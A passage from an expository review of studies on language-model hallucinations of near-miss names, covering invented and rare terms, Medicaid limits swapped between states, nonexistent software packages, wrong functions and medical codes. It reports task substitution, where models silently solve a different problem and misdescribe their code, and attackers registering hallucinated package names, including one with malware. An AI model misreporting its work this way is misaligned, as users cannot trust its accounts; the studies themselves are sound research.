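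If models rely on what they know about similar terms, they should hallucinate more about invented terms that closely resemble real ones. Jung and Gonen found a weak correlation of this kind (0.21). They measured how similar each invented term or name was to the real one it came from, and counted how many of 28 answers about it were hallucinations (four questions to each of seven open models).

All seven models showed the tendency, so it is probably not specific to one of them. But with a correlation of 0.21, similarity accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how the terms rank (0.21² ≈ 0.04). Terms that a language model rated as more probable word sequences also led to more hallucinations, with a correlation of 0.19. Both results fit Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can switch off a model's refusal. However, the count includes hallucinations of every kind, so the results don't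 show that the models described the original terms.

*KG-FPQ* (2024) deliberately varied how close a false term was to the subject of a question, though it tested models that are now old. It took true facts from a knowledge graph, a network of links between people, places and things, and replaced one item in each fact to create a false premise for a question. Models made more errors when the replacement was a neighbour of the question's subject in the network, and most became more accurate as the number of links between the two increased.

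Marie Curie, for instance, was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris. Both cities would be close to her in such a network, and Lima would be much further away. A question that assumes she was born in Paris should therefore mislead a model more often than one that assumes she was born in Lima.

Similarly, people answer the question about Moses and the ark as if it were about Noah. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) says this illusion has clear parallels in language models.

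### What invented terms show about rare ones

People usually ask about real terms, so the results for invented ones matter most if models treat rare real terms the same way. To test whether they do, Jung and Gonen added real terms and names that appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones that appear at least 500 times. They compared how often eight models abstained on each group, using four questions about terms and four about names, for a total of 64 comparisons.

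Models that abstained more often on invented terms also tended to abstain more often on rare terms, with a correlation of 0.777. The correlation between invented and common terms was only 0.306. If differences in the models' general caution fully explained the first correlation, the second should have been similar. Models therefore seem to treat rare terms much like invented ones.

Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare terms. The researchers sorted the abstentions into five types and compared the mix of types between groups. For the median model, 9% of the abstentions on invented terms would have to change type to match the mix for rare terms, and 43% would have to change to match the mix for common terms. With common terms, models more often accepted that the term was real and declined only to give a date or place.

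The similarity between rare and invented terms has limits. Dolma was the training data for only one of the eight models, OLMo, so a term that is rare in Dolma may be more common in the other models' training data. The researchers also compared only how often models answered and how they declined, not whether the answers about rare terms were right. A model trained on five sentences about "crimson" could describe it correctly, but no model can correctly describe "entermolecule", because the term is invented. The hallucination rate for invented terms therefore doesn't estimate the error rate for rare ones. A remedy that works for invented terms may also fail for rare ones. A web search that finds nothing can prompt a model to abstain, but a search for a rare term may return a few pages that the model still misinterprets.

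Some substitutions are also easier to recognise with real terms, because questions about them have correct answers. Münch and colleagues asked models for the biosafety level of real bacteria, which determines the precautions a laboratory must take. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified all eight species in the data that require level 3, for dangerous microbes. But it assigned the same level to some *Brucella* species that belong in level 1, the lowest, including *Brucella cytisi*. Other *Brucella* species cause serious disease, and taxonomists moved *B. cytisi* into the genus only recently. Münch and colleagues think the model probably classified it based on its dangerous relatives.

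### The right number for the wrong state

Asking the same question about every member of a class finds such errors more systematically. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, did this with Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, whose income limits vary by state. The questions covered the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of the 153 questions twice, without web search and with little or no reasoning. Because Feng had the correct figures for every state, a program could check whether a wrong answer for one state was the right answer for another.

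GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's figure, 405% of the federal poverty level, as the limit for infants in New Mexico. Claude gave Kentucky's figure, 218%, for one of Indiana's limits. Overall, 19.9% of GPT's answers and 12.7% of Claude's matched another state's current figure. These percentages exclude answers that also matched a federal standard or any current or earlier figure Feng had for the same limit in the right state. In the main count, which required a model to give the same number on both attempts, GPT gave another state's figure for 25 of the 153 questions and Claude for 10.

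That rule partly explains the gap between the models. GPT's two attempts agreed on 93% of questions and Claude's on 77%, so Claude had fewer chances to make the same error twice. Feng also counted the questions where either attempt gave another state's figure and found 34 for GPT and 27 for Claude, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The count depends even more on which other explanations for a wrong number are considered. Claude gave 41% as the limit for parents in Oklahoma. That is Iowa's current figure, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018, so Claude may have given an outdated figure for Oklahoma rather than Iowa's. Some published figures also include an extra 5 percentage points for income that the rules disregard, so each state has two versions of the same limit. Feng repeated the count with increasingly complete records for the state in the question.

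| Wrong answers that match another state, after excluding | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 37 | 47 |
| the state's second version and some of its earlier figures | 16 | 32 |
| the second version and all its figures since 2018 (the main count) | 10 | 25 |
| every number in the state's entries in the official data book | 8 | 15 |

A researcher who checked only for matches with other states would have counted three to five times as many substitutions as one who used the fullest records. Any count of swapped dates, prices or doses could be too high for the same reason, since similar things often share a value.

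Even the strictest count can include coincidences. The 51 places have between 30 and 36 different values for each limit, so a model that guesses a plausible number will sometimes match another state's figure. Feng also tested whether the figures a model gave correctly for one state tended to reappear as its wrong answers for others. Neither model showed a clear tendency, but only 35 cases had a figure unique to one state, too few to rule it out. The matches show that the models gave figures that are correct for another state, but not that they were answering about that state.

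In the scientist test by Hu and colleagues, coincidence is less of a problem because the model has to name one of two people. But the test supplies the wrong name, so it can't show which name a model would produce on its own. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) looked at names that models produced freely. In roughly 40 to 70% of the wrong answers, the name was more popular than the correct one. In 20 to 40%, it appeared together with the subject of the question more often than the correct name did.

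These figures are consistent with models replacing rare names with common ones, as the translation system did when it wrote "Chan" for "Fauci", but they are hard to interpret without knowing how popular the alternatives were. When the right answer is obscure, most other names are more popular, so even a random choice would usually look like a preference for popular names. Hu and colleagues knew both candidates for every question, so they could compare how famous the two were, and they found no preference for the more famous scientist.

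## Counts of similar-name errors in code and medicine

Programming and medicine have official lists of valid names and codes, so a program can check whether a wrong answer names something real. Suppose a paint catalogue lists both "crimson" and "red". If a model calls a crimson paint "crimsonite", looking up the word would show that the model invented a name resembling a real one. If the model calls it "red", the lookup would not reveal the mistake, because "red" is also in the catalogue.

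### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models, including GPT-4 and CodeLlama, write 576,000 answers to programming questions in Python and JavaScript. To find out which packages each answer needed, they searched it for install commands and also asked the model. They then looked up every name in lists from the two registries.

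Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent names was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for models with downloadable weights. The researchers also measured the edit distance from each of 76,489 invented Python names to the nearest real package name.

| Edits to the nearest real package | Share of invented Python names |
|---|---|
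| 1 or 2 | 13.4% |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

About half of the names were therefore within five edits of a real one, compared with about 86% in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*. The figures support Spracklen and colleagues' conclusion that most inventions are not small spelling slips. They also suggest that names ten or more edits from any real package, a fifth of the total, probably have no theme in common with one. That doesn't follow, because edit distance compares only letters. For example, "pdf-merge" and "merge-pdf" contain the same words but are eight edits apart.

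Confusion between languages explains some of the errors, since 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages. A few of these matches may be coincidences, because the researchers put the number of npm packages at 5.1 million. Outdated knowledge explains very little, as only 0.17% of the names had belonged to deleted Python packages.

Many of the invented names also recurred. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Random token choice can't explain a name that returns every time. Three of the four models examined more closely could also tell their own invented names from real ones with over 75% accuracy when asked directly. As with the scientists' names, a model can produce an error that it would reject if asked differently.

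In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek's rate was 4.8%, and it was the only model with downloadable weights, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this group.

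All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these were one edit away from a real package's name. Allowing two edits would raise the number to 81, but Churilov argues that this increase means little. PyPI now has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so a made-up name can easily be two edits from one of them by chance. The same objection applies to the smallest distances in the table above, though less strongly because PyPI had only about 573,000 packages at the time.

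These counts also depend on what researchers accept as a valid name. Python programmers install a package called PyYAML but write "yaml" in the program that uses it, and a careless researcher would count the second name as invented. When Churilov corrected such errors and checked the names against the live registries, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) shows a larger effect for eight models. Their average rate for Python was 24.7%, but it would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python as inventions.

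### Invented and misplaced functions

Packages contain functions, named pieces of code that each do one job. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) hid one function name at a time in real programs and had three coding models fill it in. They used 3,000 examples each for Python and Java. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, gave the original name in 85.4% of the Python examples and 61.2% of the Java ones. GitHub Copilot gave it in 63.7% and 53.1%. The remaining answers weren't all errors, because a different function can sometimes do the same job.

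Zhuo and colleagues distinguish errors where the model uses a real function that doesn't suit the task from errors where the function doesn't exist. In one example of the first kind, a program needed the length of a vector, but the model chose a function that makes each of the vector's numbers positive. Both functions relate to size, so the model replaced the correct function with one similar in meaning.

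In one example, the model wrote "setCubic", which doesn't exist, instead of "checkIntervalContains". The invented name closely resembles "setQuintic", a real function that the program calls on the next line, but looks nothing like the right name. The error would count as a near miss in a study that measured the distance to the nearest real name, but not in one that measured the distance to the right name.

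Some errors fall between the two groups. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a model that, while updating code for Android's audio system, called "setStreamType" on an object that has no such function. Another class in the same system does have it.

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) made a broader count in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*. They tested six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen3 8B, on programming tasks that require particular packages. Between 8.1% and 40% of the answers used features that don't exist, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The count includes answers that gave a real function the wrong type of data, as well as wrong names. The researchers also read 200 failures from each of three test sets. In two of the sets, more than a third of these failures came from unclear tasks.

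### Solving a different task

A model can also use only real names and still answer a different request. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to fulfil as stated. Some required a package that doesn't exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. They tested 17 models with downloadable weights, released between 2023 and 2026, on these requests and on 91 similar ones that could be fulfilled. The models hallucinated on 54% of the 270 requests and refused 31%. For most of the rest, they found a legitimate solution, such as correcting a misspelled package name.

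The researchers classified 13% of the hallucinations as task substitution, in which the model silently solves a different problem or ignores one of the conditions. One task was to find the run of adjacent numbers in a list with the largest sum, considering only runs of even length. The textbook solution, which allows runs of any length, would solve a similar but more familiar problem. In 88% of the task substitutions, the code used only real packages and functions, and the error was in the model's description of what the code would do.

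The 13% is a rough figure. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned the labels, and it agreed with a human on the type of behaviour in only 67% of the hallucinations they both labelled. Also, dropping a condition isn't always the same as switching to a similar task.

However, the category leaves out some answers that seem to describe a neighbour. When asked to use "dotenv-vault-lite", an npm package that doesn't exist, DeepSeek V3.2 explained how to install it and listed settings called "path", "encoding" and "debug". The real package dotenv does the same job and has settings with those names. The model had apparently described dotenv under the invented name, but such an answer would count as fabrication because the code calls a package that doesn't exist. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated on this request.

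Resemblance to a real name could help models or mislead them. They hallucinated on only 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, since they usually recognised the real package and used it. With invented npm names like "dotenv-vault-lite", they hallucinated 94% of the time. These names combine plausible parts and have no visible mistake to correct. Larger models did only moderately better on invented packages and features, with hallucination rates falling from 88% for the smallest models to 61% for the largest.

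### Medical codes

Hospitals and insurers record diagnoses and treatments as short codes. In ICD-10-CM, the American system for diagnoses, E10.9 means type 1 diabetes without complications and E11.9 means the same for type 2. The first three characters of a code give its category, and later ones add detail.

In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 the official descriptions of more than 27,000 medical codes from a New York hospital system and asked for the codes. GPT-4 did best in the December 2023 test, but it got more than half of the codes wrong in each of three coding systems.

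| System | Right | Wrong codes that exist | Wrong codes that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM (older diagnosis codes) | 45.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| ICD-10-CM (diagnosis codes) | 33.9% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| CPT (procedure codes) | 49.8% | 93.9% | 6.1% |

The last two columns are shares of the wrong answers. Unlike the package studies, this one counts real names that are wrong, and these make up the great majority of the wrong answers.

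Two physicians graded answers for 200 codes from each coding system to see how many wrong codes were close in meaning to the right one. GPT-4 got 43 ICD-9-CM codes and 46 ICD-10-CM codes wrong. In each system, 11 of the wrong codes, or about a quarter, meant the same as the right code or something broader. For GPT-3.5, the shares were 33% in ICD-9-CM and 23% in ICD-10-CM. The physicians agreed only moderately well, and the percentages are imprecise because there were so few errors.

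Giving a broader medical code than the correct one is like writing "red" for "crimson". The broader code is true of the patient, but insurers reject it if it is too vague. Of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes in the full test, 12.7% were real codes but too vague for billing.

Comparing characters instead of meanings gives a much larger share of similar codes. In the full test, 86.5% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes matched at least three consecutive characters of the right code. Soroush and colleagues report that errors were most likely after the third character, which suggests that the model often found the right category and then picked the wrong code within it. Many of these errors would be sibling terms, which the physicians' count of equivalent and broader codes leaves out.

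Models did better on codes that the hospitals used often. GPT-4 got 33.9% of ICD-10-CM codes exactly right in the full test and 75.5% in the physicians' sample, which gave more weight to common codes. A likely reason is that the less common codes also appeared less often in the training data, although the researchers couldn't count them there.

Similarity doesn't explain every wrong code. For nearly all the models, the most frequently repeated wrong procedure code was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins, which are chemicals involved in making blood. The researchers found no pattern among the repeated codes. They look more like default guesses than near matches for the right code.

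Later studies use newer models but mostly different tasks. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had an F1 score of 0.87 out of 1 on ICD-10-CM coding of 500 clinical notes. F1 combines the share of the model's codes that were right with the share of the right codes that it found. However, the researchers compared only the first three characters of each code. A model that recorded the wrong kind of type 2 diabetes would still have received full credit, so the score doesn't measure the swaps that were most common in GPT-4's errors.

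In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, training versions of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 on medical codes greatly reduced most types of error, including codes that don't exist. But errors in the level of detail sometimes became more common, because the models gave more specific codes where they had previously given broad ones. Similarly, a model that stops writing "red" for every shade has more chances to confuse crimson with scarlet.

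### Why the shares cannot be averaged

| What researchers counted | Overall error rate | Share that resembles something real |
|---|---|---|
| Invented Python packages, older models | 15.8% of packages named | 13.4% within two edits of a real package |
| Names that all five newer models invented | 3.6–5.0% of package mentions, per model | 52% one edit from a real package |
| Hallucinations on the programming requests | 54% of requests | 13% solved a different task |
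| GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes | 66% of all codes | 24% equivalent or broader, in the physicians' sample |

The last column averages about 26%, but that average doesn't describe any particular model or kind of error. The first two rows include only invented packages, because both studies count a real package as correct even if it doesn't suit the task. The third row includes both code that relies on nonexistent names and real code that doesn't do what the model claims. The errors in the last row are mostly swaps to real codes, and some of those swaps are harmless.

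The rows also measure different kinds of resemblance. The package studies compared the spelling of each made-up name with that of the closest real name, even if that package was unrelated to the task, while the physicians compared the meaning of each code with that of the correct one. Similar spelling often indicates similar meaning in ICD-10-CM because the codes are arranged in a hierarchy, but package names have no such system.

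Even within one study, the share of similar-name errors depends on whether names or mentions are counted. Of the 104 invented package names that all five models had in common, 54 (52%) were one edit from a real package, but those 54 made up 58% of the mentions of shared names. The 52% also can't show that newer models stay closer to real names than older ones did, because it leaves out most of the 2,282 names that at least one of the models invented, and the names that several models invent independently may well be the most natural mistakes.

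We would expect resemblance if models substitute similar names, but it can arise in other ways. Churilov suggests that tutorials sometimes refer to a package by an informal name, in which case the model is repeating its training data accurately. Models may also extend a naming pattern too far. For example, they tried to install "@ember/service", which is a real part of the Ember framework but doesn't exist as a separate package. Soroush and colleagues point to tokenisers, which split medical codes without regard to their hierarchy.

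To separate these causes, researchers could search a model's training data for the invented names. Copying would be the simpler explanation if "@ember/service" often appeared there in install commands, while the case for generalising from similar names would be stronger if it never did. Researchers would also need a baseline, such as a set of names of the same length that a program assembles from common word parts, to measure how close those names come to real package names.

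A lack of resemblance is equally hard to interpret, because comparing spellings misses swaps such as "red" for "crimson".

### What checks against official lists miss

A program can look up every name a model writes and reject those that aren't on the official list. This works well against invented names but does little when most errors are real names used in place of the right ones. Removing all the nonexistent codes from GPT-4's ICD-10-CM answers would have raised the share of correct codes only from 34% to about 39%.

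The same limit applies to code. Of the hallucinations Dasu and colleagues collected, 47% involved installing or using something that doesn't exist, which a check could detect. Another 43% used only real names but made false claims about what the code did. An invented name can also match a real one by accident. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package called "pywfm" for reading files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals. PyPI has a package of that name, but it is for an unrelated statistical method.

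Anyone can add a package to PyPI or npm, so attackers can make an invented name valid by registering it. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a test by Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models kept recommending "huggingface-cli". Both parts of the name were right, but the correct form puts "cli" in square brackets. Lanyado published a harmless package under the wrong name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. In Churilov's study, about 1% of the invented names gained a real package within six months, and at least one of these packages contained malware, which a check that the name existed would not have caught.

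Another approach is to give the model valid names before it answers. This reduced the average rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% in the test of eight models. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 33 models chose primary care codes with search results in the prompt, and most almost never invented a code. But the models still confidently chose wrong codes and rarely declined to choose, and some picked a valid code even for a description that made no sense.

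Some systems go further and force the output to be valid. Miranda-Pena and colleagues restricted three small models to functions and settings that appear in the packages' documentation. On one set of tasks, this cut the share of IBM Granite's answers that used nonexistent features from 10.4% to 6.7%, but its share of correct programs also fell, from 8.9% to 6.5%. Gemma 2 used nonexistent features more often on the same tasks when restricted. In one example, a model asked to draw a horizontal chart used a setting that didn't exist. The restriction made it use real settings instead, but they didn't make the chart horizontal.

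A correction program can itself create a similar-name swap. *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* describes one that finds the ten official codes closest in meaning to a diagnosis, drug or procedure and has a model pick the most plausible one. If the right code isn't among the ten, the program can replace an obviously invented answer with a valid code for something else. The designers reduced this risk by keeping the original answer when the closest match was poor.

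Drug and gene names pose the same problem for a list check. Hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, differs by three letters from hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. BRCA1 and BRCA2 are different genes whose names differ by one digit. All four names are valid, so a lookup would accept either name in a pair in place of the other. To catch such a swap, a program has to compare what the name stands for with what the user needs. Checking the official use of hydralazine against a prescription for itching would reveal the error, just as reading the description of "pywfm" would show that it can't open oscilloscope files.
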